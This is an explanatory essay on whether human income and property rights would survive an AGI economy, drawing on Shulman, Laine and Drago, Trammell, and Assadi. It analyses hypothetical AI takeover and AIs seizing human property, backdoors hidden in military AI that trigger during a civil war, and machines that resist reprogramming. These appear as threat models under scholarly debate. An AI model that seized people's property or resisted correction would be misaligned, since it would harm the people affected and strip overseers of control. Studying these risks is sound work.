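# Breakdown of human property rights in an AI-run economy

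## What did Carl Shulman say people would live on after AGI?

Most households today live on wages. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the work people can do, including physical work through robots. If it did that work more cheaply, few people could live on wages. They would have to live on what they own or on government payments, and both depend on someone with power continuing to honour their claims. Human property rights would break down if that stopped. Governments might take the property or cancel the payments, AI systems might ignore human claims, or the claims might lose their value while the law stayed in force.

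Economists divide income into what labour earns and what capital earns. Capital is productive property such as machines, data centres, land and company shares. According to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, about 60% of output has gone to wages and 30–40% to owners for hundreds of years, despite all the automation since the Industrial Revolution. Owners collect their share because other people, and whoever enforces the law, respect their property rights, which are claims to use, earn from and sell what they own. A transfer is a payment from the state to a person, such as a pension or a basic income. Resource rent is income from owning something whose supply can't grow however high its price goes, such as land, minerals or sunlight.

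Carl Shulman has given one of the more detailed accounts of what people would live on once labour's share of income collapses. He is an independent researcher who, by 2024, had been thinking about cheap human-level AI for about 20 years. He gave the account in a two-part podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers. Nearly everything he said about income is in the first part, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, released on 27 June 2024. The second part, on government and politics, came out on 5 July.

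### The economy he pictures

A shortage of workers limits growth today. A country that doubles its factories without doubling its workforce gets less out of each factory. Once AI and robots can do every job, Shulman argued, investment can produce labour too, and the whole industrial system can copy itself. He used payback times to estimate how fast this could happen. A leading AI chip cost about $30,000 at the time; if it did the work of a professional on $100 an hour, it would earn back its cost in 300 hours. The best solar panels already take less than a year to generate the energy used to make them, and he thought better technology could cut that to about a month. Output would then double within months, and go on doubling until industry ran out of metals, places to put solar panels, or the Earth's capacity to shed waste heat.

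That ceiling is very high. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and capturing 5–10% of it would give each person around a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, a million watts could power 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI per person. Shulman valued this at more than $50 billion of skilled labour per person per year. He was rounding up, since 50,000 minds working around the clock at $100 an hour come to about $44 billion. The figure is not a forecast of anyone's income, because it uses today's prices, and the price of skilled labour would collapse if AI supplied that much of it.

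The same abundance undermines wages. No employer needs to pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the job, and the electricity for a 20-watt mind costs less than a cent an hour, before hardware. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), which Shulman wrote with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes firms adding digital workers until a worker's wage only just covers the cost of producing and running it. When natural resources are the limit, that wage can settle at what a machine needs to keep running, which may be less than a human needs to survive. At that point, they wrote, redistribution becomes "a matter of life and death".

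In the interview, Shulman was less bleak about wages, at least for a while. Until industry had built enough robots, people would do the manual work while AI systems supplied the skill, and he allowed that a typical wage might even rise to $500,000 a year. His answer about what people would live on does not depend on whether wages rise.

Some economists expect people to keep earning because customers will want a human nanny or waiter. Shulman doubted this because, if incomes are roughly equal, an hour of someone else's service costs about what you earn in an hour, and few parents would mind a stranger's child all day and night to buy inferior human care for their own. His argument is persuasive under that condition. But if a few people owned nearly everything, others might well have reason to wait on them, so the argument partly presupposes that redistribution has already succeeded.

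### Redistribution from a much larger economy

Wiblin asked whether people who had saved nothing would end up as an underclass. Shulman said he was not worried, mainly because governments already redistribute a noticeable share of what their countries produce. In some places, redistribution and government spending together reach about half of GDP. If output grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold and the share redistributed stays the same, the recipients become very rich.

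If output per person grows by a factor of *g* and the state shares out a fraction *s* of output equally among its people, each person receives *s* × *g* times today's average income. If output per person grows a hundredfold and the state shares out 1% of it, somebody who owns nothing and earns nothing still receives today's average income. If the state shares out 50%, that person receives fifty times today's average.

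The 1% figure came from Wiblin, who suggested that redistributing 1% of global GDP might be enough for everyone to live in luxury. If GDP grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would give each person only today's world average of around $13,000 a year, which is not luxury, although the money would buy far more medical or legal help than it does now. Luxury for everyone at 1% would take something closer to a thousandfold increase. Shulman's phrase "hundreds of times richer" also fits a thousandfold increase better than a hundredfold one, and the half of GDP that he mentioned includes roads and armies as well as payments to people. These points do little to weaken the argument, because the growth he has in mind is well over a thousandfold once industry moves into space.

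Shulman expected democracies to redistribute more than they do now because they could raise taxes with less harm to the economy. Heavy taxes on wages and investment discourage work and investment, which leaves the state less to share out. Taxing the rent from natural resources largely avoids this problem. Suppose a patch of desert can yield $100 of output a year, using machines that cost $60 a year to build and run. The remaining $40 is resource rent. If the state auctions the right to use the patch, firms will bid up to about $40, and the winner will produce as much as an owner who paid nothing, because the sunlight arrives regardless. A $50 annual tax on the machines would leave the patch empty, because costs would exceed output. In an economy that has grown until only resources limit it, most of the surplus is rent, and a government can collect it with, in Shulman's words, "minimal disincentive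 effect".

Shulman's claim that redistribution would be nearly costless applies to the mature economy. While industry is still doubling every few months, growth depends on investment, and a heavy tax on investment would slow growth much as it would today. People could therefore lose their wages before redistribution becomes nearly costless. Existing levels of taxation might be enough to support them in the meantime, if output has already grown a great deal by then.

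Voters would have a strong motive to support redistribution. Shulman imagined a typical person who could earn $500,000 a year in wages or receive $100 million a year from redistributed land and resource revenue. His numbers were illustrative, but a ratio of 200 to 1 leaves plenty of room for error, and he thought that in democracies the choice "would not be a close call".

A harder problem is that countries start with unequal resources. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Australia and Canada have two or three. Shulman answered that most of the Earth's natural resources lie outside any state's territory, mainly in and over the oceans. If waste heat limits industry, states might agree on quotas for emitting it, divided by population, past economic contribution or some mixture. The rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity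 for shedding heat as Earth does, and he suggested that each nation might get a share of it, or that some portion might go directly to individuals.

Nobody today holds a heat quota or a personal share of the asteroids. The first country to reach the asteroids could simply occupy them, so Shulman wanted states to negotiate assurances in advance. Respecting existing property would not be enough to deliver this part of the income he describes, because somebody would first have to create the property and hand it out.

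People may also own the wrong kind of property. Shulman remarked that "old capital goods", and other things people might invest in now, could lose value relative to natural resources or entitlements to them. He did not elaborate, but a factory is worth no more than it costs to build a better one, and in his economy that cost keeps falling, while the supply of equatorial desert is fixed. Even if all property rights remain intact, savers could do extremely well or fall far behind depending on which assets they hold.

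### The condition, and what he said about property

In the formula, a small *s* multiplied by an enormous *g* is still a large number, so growth can make up for a state that pays little, but not for one that pays nothing. Shulman's optimism was therefore conditional. He said poverty would stop being a problem for citizens of a state where they have "any political influence", or where those in charge are willing to keep spending some modest portion of wealth on them.

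Wiblin pressed him on why people would keep the power to vote themselves an income if a state with robot soldiers and AI workers did not need them to fight, work or pay taxes. Shulman expected democracies to redistribute heavily, but he thought things might go "pretty badly" in dictatorships and oligarchies, which could rely on automated police and armies. What he says about democracies explains how people would use their votes but not why they would still have them, which was the main point of Wiblin's question.

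"People will prosper after AGI only if property rights are respected" is a fair summary of several passages taken together, but it is not a quotation. The phrase "property rights" appears in neither part of the interview. When Shulman mentions property, he is talking about the plant and equipment of the chipmaker TSMC, or about AI systems as the legal property of other beings. Ownership comes up in a joke about timeshares in the *Mona Lisa* and in a discussion of whether an AI could own itself. Shulman does mention "expropriating the population" in a list of abuses that dictators might commit once they no longer need their citizens. The only capital he mentions in the second part is political capital.

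Shulman discussed private saving only once, in a passage on growth models. He observed that few people put off consumption for a 2% return but many would for 100%, and that those who did would quickly have far more to reinvest. This implies that early savers could become very rich, but he never said that most people would support themselves this way. He came closest to describing a protected property right when he raised the idea of giving existing humans pensions or an endowment that later governments could not tax away, as one way for humans to survive among far more numerous AIs.

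The income Shulman describes consists mostly of transfers and resource shares, while others writing on the subject start from private wealth. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host Daniel Filan describes a world where AIs do the work and humans live off land and companies that they own. *Superintelligence 18*, an older discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, responds to his description of a future in which most humans might be idle and very poor, living on savings or state subsidies. It replies that they would do quite well if they held some capital and others did not steal or manoeuvre too much of it away. *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, is the most explicit, and says humanity's whole stake in the future depends on the survival of "our current system of laws, contracts, and property rights".

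In practice the two kinds of income overlap. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* lists both universal basic services, in which the state provides necessities for free, and universal basic capital, in which it gives people assets such as shares in AI firms so they can live off the dividends, perhaps with limits on selling. Shulman's resource shares could take either form. Anyone who lives on a pension or a shareholding would be ruined if enforcement stopped, because a pension requires the government to keep paying, and a shareholding requires it to leave the shares alone and stop others from taking them.

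Shulman came closer to this worry in writing. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) considered what would happen if digital minds sped up the pace of society, and wars, revolutions and expropriations sped up with it. If a society that suffers one large expropriation a century began to move a thousand times faster, it would suffer one about every five weeks, and no pension or share portfolio would last a human lifetime. They concluded that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections". They put the point as a conditional, and whether political upheaval would speed up in step with thought is an open question.

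Shulman said in 2024 that a transition of broadly this kind would more likely than not happen, or at least clearly begin, within 20 years. He called AI takeover a serious risk but not his median outcome. He noted that AIs which had taken over might build the same fast-growing economy for themselves, so people might not share in the growth he predicts. At the end of the second part, he told 80,000 Hours that things would more likely than not turn out "quite good", with a prosperous standard of living open to everyone. He gave no separate probability that governments would keep paying.

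## Could governments take it away?

Shulman is pessimistic about dictatorships because AI and robots could remove the reasons rulers have today for treating people tolerably. Rulers need people to serve as soldiers and police, work and pay taxes. A ruler who robs or terrorises them too freely risks mutiny, strikes and an empty treasury. Robots could take over the soldiering and policing, AI could take over the work, and the state could then raise its revenue from machines. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that this would remove the practical checks on expropriation (taking property or cancelling an entitlement without the owner's consent or fair payment), as well as on murder and torture. How people fared would depend on the intentions of whoever held power and, to some extent, on pressure from abroad.

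Shulman compared this to living in an oil state. Oil gives a government money without requiring much from its people. Norway and Alaska have managed the revenue carefully and spread it widely, while in other countries a small elite steals much of it, often through secret bank accounts.

### The intelligence curse

Rudolf Laine developed a similar argument in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). He gave three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries: Enlightenment morality, greater wealth, and a strong state's need for educated workers, prosperous consumers and free scientists. AI increases wealth and has an unclear effect on morality, but it removes the state's need for people. Strikes and threats of mutiny would no longer put pressure on a state whose economy and army ran without people. Laine thought people might still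 be better off than feudal peasants, because they would be irrelevant to their rulers, who would gain nothing by exploiting them.

Laine and Luke Drago then expanded this into an essay series, *The intelligence curse* (2025). The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. In *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* and the chapters after it, they argue that AI would have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. A state that got its income from AI would have neither reason to invest in its people.

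They also point to earlier technologies that shifted power. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite of chariot riders who could fight with it dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers, and economic inequality fell as power spread. Robot soldiers would reverse that change, since whoever commanded the factories could raise an army alone.

The argument works better for schools than for pensions. A state that no longer needs engineers loses its economic reason to train them, but it never had an economic reason to support the very old. Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of Epoch AI observe that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour it does not value highly, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. But today's pensioners can vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves. Those payments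 show that a state can support unproductive people for a long time while productive people want it to, but not what would happen if nobody was productive.

Drago and Laine add that a state that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind its rivals. How far it fell behind would depend on how much it gave away. Suppose growth is proportional to what a country reinvests, and one country gives its people 1% of what it would have reinvested. By the time its rival has doubled its industry 12 times, that country has doubled its own 11.88 times and is about 8% smaller. If it gives away half, it has doubled only six times and is 1/64 the size of its rival. Competition during the boom is therefore a strong argument only against large payments. Small ones could still make people rich if output grew as much as Shulman expects.

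Drago and Laine think the outcome is avoidable. They want to build technology that keeps people economically useful, and to strengthen democratic institutions. If AI does all work better and more cheaply than people, such technology can only delay the outcome, and people would have to rely on democratic institutions.

### What the evidence from oil states supports

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) is the best-known early test of whether oil harms democracy. Ross used 2,183 yearly observations of 113 states between 1971 and 1997, and scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10. He adjusted for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD club of industrialised countries, and the state's democracy score five years earlier. In his model, a state as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait, at roughly 45% of GDP, loses 1.5 points because of its oil. Exports of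 other minerals did similar damage, but food exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and sends less money straight to the government.

The harm was much greater in poor countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year. Its democracy score falls by 0.93 over five years if its income per person starts at $800, but by only 0.16 if it starts at $8,000. Large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

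According to a footnote in the same article, the link between oil and a lack of democracy was no longer statistically significant when Ross compared each country only with itself at other times. Some lasting feature of these countries, such as their colonial history, might therefore explain both their reliance on oil and their lack of democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pressed this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over much longer periods, with data reaching back to 1800, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. Some of their tests even suggested that resources helped democracy.

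Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) by reworking the same data. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced curse from about 1980. They attribute this to the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured oil revenue that foreign companies used to keep. If they are right, oil does harm when the money goes directly to the ruler, and a government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would be in much the same position.

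Ross had already reviewed the wider literature in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. That is bad for people who already live under one, but it doesn't show that oil brings down established democracies. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

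Norway's example is not conclusive for AI, however. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue, so the government still depends on Norwegians for most of the rest, and for its army and police. Every oil state so far has needed its people to some extent.

These studies also measure democracy, and people can lose their vote while their payments continue. One mechanism Ross discusses is that governments spend oil money on the public to weaken demands for democracy. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person and an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly and cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained very poor.

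The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute much of the difference to fear, arguing that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who pays people out of fear can go back to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could leave rulers with no revolt to fear. This seems to me the most worrying part of the comparison, because the generous autocracies would otherwise be the reassuring cases.

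### A dictator with robot police

Wiblin suggested that a dictator might keep the rule of law for his own protection, since someone who breaks old agreements can't be sure of coming out ahead. Shulman agreed that this might restrain him, but added that a regime could build robot police that obey only the dictator, or ones that also answer to a parliament, a politburo or a larger electorate. Whichever arrangement it chose could be very hard to change later.

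The rulers' interest in law may also protect only the rulers. Twenty members of a politburo who shared control of the police would each want the others to respect their property. They could agree on that without extending the same protection to anyone else. Automation could make this settlement permanent, just as it could a good one.

Laine was unsure whether robot armies would make coups easier or harder. Fewer people would need to cooperate, but software could limit the orders each commander could give. How well those limits worked would depend on who wrote them, and a dictator would probably set his own.

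Shulman had more hope for emigration. If some rich countries were humane, people could leave the others, and a callous regime might not mind letting them go because it would not need them. But Laine expected immigration to become harder, since countries admit migrants largely for the economic benefits, which disappear when people's work has no value. A very rich country could still afford to take in refugees out of kindness, and Shulman's argument needs only a few such countries. Even then, emigrants would escape with their lives but perhaps not their property, since the regime they left could keep their land and cancel their pensions.

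Even small gifts might help people a great deal in such a rich world. Laine calculated what would happen if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners. After 16 doublings of that wealth, a roughly 70,000-fold increase, the gift would be worth $500,000 for every person on Earth. The doublings would take four years if wealth doubled every three months. His calculation assumes that the billionaires keep their own wealth and that dictators let the money through.

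### A government that never leaves office

Democracies face a related danger because AI could shift the balance of power between elections. Shulman compared a fixed four- or five-year term during an AI boom to electing a British prime minister in 1800 who would still be in office today. A government in power when robots replaced soldiers could entrench itself before the next election.

In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that democracies usually avoid coups because each faction expects to do better by following the rules. The losers of an election expect decent treatment and another chance to win. Many soldiers and officials would also refuse to help overthrow the constitution. If obedient machines replaced them, plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

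Shulman therefore wanted the machines to refuse illegal orders, as the law already requires of human soldiers. They would also have to resist illegal reprogramming, because otherwise a plotter could rewrite any machine that refused an order. He thought a large supermajority should approve the AI systems' motives and rival parties should inspect them together, much as both American parties have seats on the Federal Election Commission. He also suggested rapid court supervision and more frequent elections. Wiblin pointed out that the United States would probably need a constitutional amendment to change its election dates.

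The hardest cases are disputes about what the law requires. In several Latin American crises, Shulman noted, the president and the congress each claimed authority, the supreme court took a side or split, and the army decided the outcome. Instructing a robot army to refuse illegal orders doesn't settle whose orders are legal. The parties would have to settle many such disputes before they knew which side the answers would favour. That uncertainty might help them agree, as each would fear the other getting control first.

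They would then have to check that the AI systems had the agreed motives. A programmer might hide a backdoor that took effect only during a civil war, and testers would find it very hard to simulate one convincingly enough to expose it. Shulman compared this to searching Windows for flaws that Microsoft had planted, where intelligence agencies would find some but probably not all. He thought rivals might do better by building the system together and inspecting all its code and training data. If that failed too, they could share a simple recipe and each train their own copy, though each would then have a potentially dangerous AI.

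Machines that resist unlawful reprogramming would also resist the legitimate government if they mistook a lawful correction for an unlawful one. Shulman therefore made all of this depend on solving alignment, which means getting AI systems to have the goals and restraints that people intend.

His remedies are sensible, but most of them require a government to bind itself before it has an overwhelming advantage. He conceded that institutions resist such changes and that making them would take a lot of foresight. If a country waited until it had a robot army, it would need the consent of the army's commander.

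### Claims on the oceans and space

A country could also lose most of its expected wealth without another state taking anything it owns, since so much of that wealth would come from the unclaimed oceans and space. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate the Moon or the asteroids, but Shulman could imagine a leading power sending self-copying machines there anyway. If the machines doubled 12 times in a year, there would be 4,096 times as many, and a rival a year behind might find them already on every asteroid.

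The leader's advantage is 2 raised to the number of doublings it completes before the rival starts. With 12 doublings, and equal growth afterwards, the leader would occupy 99.98% of the available resources when they ran out. If industry doubled only every six months, a one-year lead would give a ratio of 4 to 1, or 80%. If it doubled once a year, the leader would get two thirds. The near-monopoly therefore depends on very fast copying, although the rival would get at most a third even in these slower cases.

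Shulman argued that the gap could last indefinitely. The rival might soon have equally good technology, but it would have no unclaimed resources to use it on, and its industry would be too small to dislodge the leader by force. Its citizens would keep their existing property but get almost none of the new wealth.

Shulman wanted countries to bargain while the country leading in AI still needed them. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and American export controls work much better with Dutch cooperation. Dutch politicians could therefore ask for treaty assurances that the United States would not seize the oceans and space, or use AI to interfere in Dutch elections. He also thought the Netherlands should develop enough AI expertise of its own to check the models, and perhaps place staff in American data centres.

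Wiblin asked what would stop the United States from swapping the model once it had a decisive advantage. Shulman answered that AI systems as capable as people could report an attempt to steal or reprogram them, and that they would by then be running the physical defence of the economy anyway. This could make a treaty self-enforcing if the inspections worked. If they didn't, the Dutch would have only a written promise from a country that no longer needed their machines. Shulman still thought the great powers had a motive to agree early, because each would probably dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy dominating the others.

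### Which kind of income is hardest to cancel?

The form in which people receive their income affects how easily a government can take it away. In June 2026 Trammell and Ho ranked the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives to citizens. From least to most control, the proposals were private philanthropy, a universal basic income, a sovereign wealth fund (a pool of investments that the state owns), and shares that individuals own themselves. They also described free public services but did not rank them.

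Control over capital is not quite the same as safety from one's own government.

| Scheme | What a person has | How a government could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A promise of regular cash | Stop paying, or let inflation shrink the payments |
| Free services | Access to things such as housing, food or medical care | Close the services or let them deteriorate |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A claim on what the state chooses to distribute | Keep the dividends |
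| Individual shares | Legal title to part of a company | Confiscate the shares or tax the dividends away |

A wealth fund ranks above a basic income because the state can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. This helps a country deal with powerful companies, but it does little for citizens whose own government turns against them, since that government already holds the assets. Alaska's fund pays residents in cash and Norway's pays for public services, but the state controls the capital in both places.

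Free services may be the easiest to erode, because a government can let a hospital decline for years without announcing a cut. People also can't store medical care for later, whereas someone with a basic income can save part of it and buy shares, which might leave them with something if the payments stop. Trammell and Ho cite this as a reason to give people cash and let them choose, though they recognise that many might save too little because they expect the payments to continue.

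Individually held shares look hardest to revoke. Owners can vote them and receive dividends without waiting for the state to pass the money on. A government would have to act openly against millions of people to confiscate them, and if rich and poor held the same shares, it would also threaten the rich. Confiscation would still be possible, because owners depend on courts and share registers to recognise their title, and a 100% tax on dividends would make that title worthless.

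Trammell and Ho also consider a stronger version, in which each citizen owns particular machines and has a device that can direct them, shut them down or destroy them. Citizens could then withdraw their capital as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho offer this mainly as an illustration and warn of immense risks if a state builds such devices badly. The devices would restore some of the leverage that automation removes, but robot police could confiscate them, so a government would have to hand them out while it still depended on human police.

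## Would AI systems have reasons to respect human property?

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) forecasts what would happen to wealth if AI did all the work and property rights still held. Today, if the rich keep adding machines, they run short of people to operate them, so returns on capital fall and wages rise. Full automation would end this effect, and income would follow wealth, which is much more concentrated than income is now. On the Gini scale, 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. American incomes score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and holdings of public shares well over 0.9. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think income inequality might settle at about 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Since the rich tend to save more and invest better, inequality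 would keep growing. Without a global tax on capital, nearly everything would end up belonging to the most patient heirs of whoever was richest when automation arrived.

The forecast assumes that AIs capable of running the whole economy would still honour humans' shares. The technology analyst Ben Thompson thought it odd that AI could become so capable and still obey the property law of 2025. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists assumptions he thinks Trammell and Patel left unstated, including that humans remain the main owners of capital and that others respect their claims at any scale, up to whole galaxies. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

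Trammell and Patel present their forecast as conditional on one model of inequality, and Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows from its assumptions. But those assumptions matter more than the conclusion, because if AIs ignored human property, it would make little difference which humans had owned most of it.

An AI might leave human property alone because it would lose more than it gained by robbing people, or because its developers had made it want people to do well.

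### What robbery would cost the robbers

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, has made the most detailed case that AIs wouldn't benefit from robbing people. In *The case for AI property rights*, he proposes letting AIs earn wages and own things, so that they depend on the same rules that protect people. He means future AIs with lasting goals, not the chatbots of early 2026.

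Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi thinks the biggest reason they don't is that every other owner would wonder who was next. People would stop working and investing, and the states would find little to buy with what they took.

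He also points to Russia after the revolution, when the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. He acknowledges that war did some of that damage. The Bolsheviks also took farms and factories from the people who were running them, whereas human owners in a fully automated economy wouldn't be running anything. The damage from confiscating their property would therefore have to come from the fear it caused among AIs.

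Assadi's argument is a comparison between what the robbers take and what they expect to lose later. Suppose a group of AIs owns *a* and people own *h*. If the group seizes everything people own, it expects to lose a fraction *L* of its enlarged holdings through later robberies and weaker investment. Leaving out the cost of fighting, robbery pays if

(*a* + *h*) × (1 − *L*) > *a*, which is the same as *L* < *h* / (*a* + *h*).

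Say the group owns 60% of the world's wealth, other AIs own 30% and people own 10%. Robbing people would raise the group's holdings from 60 to 70, so the group gains if it expects to lose less than a seventh of that 70, or about 14%, as a result. If the robbery creates a 10% chance that someone later takes everything the group has, and makes whatever it keeps worth 5% less, the group can expect to end up with 70 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 59.85, slightly less than it started with. If the chance of being robbed is only 5%, it can expect about 63, which is more than it started with.

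These numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on *L*. They also suggest that people might be safer owning less. If people held only 1% of the world's wealth, the group would lose by robbing them in both cases. That assumes a small robbery would frighten other AIs as much as a large one, which is doubtful.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, questioned whether AIs would be frightened. He argued that they could agree to rob only those who contribute nothing, so a working AI would have no reason to think it was next. Assadi replied that a working AI will become obsolete once better models arrive. It will then be living off its savings, just as people are, and won't want a rule that lets others rob those who contribute nothing.

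This is a good reply as long as AIs keep improving and the old ones can't upgrade themselves. Filan suggested that some AIs might be as good as physics allows and never fear replacement. Assadi answered that these AIs would still employ lesser ones, which might respond to a robbery with a "general strike" or demand higher pay. The lesser AIs could threaten to destroy the computers they run on, leaving nothing to steal.

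But the top AIs could replace strikers with copies of themselves, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi thought the top AIs would still want small, cheap models for repetitive work, and would have to build new ones if they destroyed the old ones. However, they could build the new models without property or any desire for it, so those models would have no reason to strike.

### When robbery would be safe

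Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs could rob people without endangering themselves. The clearest case is a single AI that outgrows the rest of the world and can do everything it needs alone, so it would have no partners to alarm. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software, at 5–10%.

That estimate depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if the answer is more than one and slows down if it is less. Assadi thinks the recent figure is about as likely as not to exceed one, but researchers were also adding chips and data during that period. In an explosion, the supply of chips would be nearly fixed and AIs would have to produce their own data, so he expects lower returns. He also expected AIs to join the economy gradually because they were very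 good at some tasks and very bad at others. That reason weakens as the gaps in their abilities close.

AIs might also coordinate so well that they wouldn't need property rules among themselves. Assadi doubts this because intelligence doesn't remove the two main obstacles to a bargain: each side has private information, and neither can bind its future self. AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one of them might hide a backdoor in it. He also doesn't think AIs need to be perfectly equal to people to live under the same law, just as Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach even though it is far better organised than he is.

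The ice-cream seller is a weak example, because police and courts more powerful than Amazon protect them both. If AIs staffed the police and courts, people would need some other reason to expect protection. Filan's less comforting comparison was with pigs, which people kill even though pigs plainly don't want to die. Assadi answered that pigs don't respect anyone else's life either, and that most people have never considered that more powerful beings might one day copy how people treat pigs. But Filan noted that people who work on AI risk have certainly considered it, and most of them still aren't vegetarian. So the wish to set a good precedent for one's successors appears to be a fairly weak motive.

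The remaining possibility is a rule that protects only AIs' property. Mowshowitz thinks AIs might well adopt one if people were slow to lose their wealth by other means, and says societies have often robbed groups that were rich but powerless. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups never lead to a war of extermination. He argues that many AIs would work in organisations with people, and might have more in common with their human partners than with rival AIs. He adds that denying AIs rights would itself create the division between AIs and people, as slavery created one in Haiti, where the first emperor ordered the killing of the French in 1804.

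A rule protecting only AIs' property is the most serious of the three exceptions because it would still cover an AI that became obsolete, so AIs could support robbing people without expecting to lose their own savings later. The rule would need only a boundary that every AI could recognise and trust the others to keep, not a single ruler or perfect coordination.

### Conquest and partial seizure

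Assadi argues that even conquerors rarely take everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols are said to have planned to turn China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. But these conquerors spared people who were useful to them. The Chinese could pay taxes and the princes could help govern, whereas in a fully automated economy, machines could do both at least as well as people.

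Assadi's clearest example of a total seizure that benefited the robbers is the British settlement of Tasmania. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and its small population had lost much of its technology. Europeans arriving around 1800 found no authorities to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a brief war and removed the few survivors to a penal settlement, where most of them died. Assadi thinks AIs would be different, because the gap between them and people would start small and both would have developed under the same property law.

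The Cherokees' history casts doubt on how much a shared legal system helps. They had adopted American farming methods, set up a government modelled on the American one and signed treaties with the United States. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration took it and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi calls this irrational, since it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars more costly. He may be right, but the Cherokees still lost their land, so his argument is reassuring only if AIs correctly judge the consequences of taking human property.

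Filan also worried that one seizure could set off others. If each of 100 AIs independently has a 0.5% chance of attempting a seizure, there is a 39% chance that at least one will. That attempt would leave the others with a weaker norm to protect. Assadi agreed that this was concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another, since they would all suffer if the system failed.

Assadi finds partial seizure harder to rule out. Thomas Jefferson wanted the tribes to take up modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Assadi thinks this plan was economically rational, though he doesn't claim it was just. A similar deal with AIs could leave people alive and comfortable but without most of their property. Such a precedent might pose little threat to AIs, because governments already tax heavily without destroying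 confidence in ownership.

Assadi expects wars, revolutions and some expropriation to continue in any case. He put the risk of something as bad as human extinction or slavery at 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He did not estimate the chance that people would merely lose much of what they own.

### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, but for a different reason. They begin with a game between people and AIs in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

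| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, because if one side broke it, there might be no court left to hear the complaint. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as some computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each bargain is worth 3 to each side and that the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 bargains, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

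They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the players are patient enough. If each side values the next round 0.1% less than the current one, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 it must exceed to beat attack. Trade can beat attack only if the discount is below 0.06% a round. This condition is easy to meet if a round lasts a day but hard to meet if it lasts a year. A small chance in each round that people will have nothing left to sell has the same effect as discounting.

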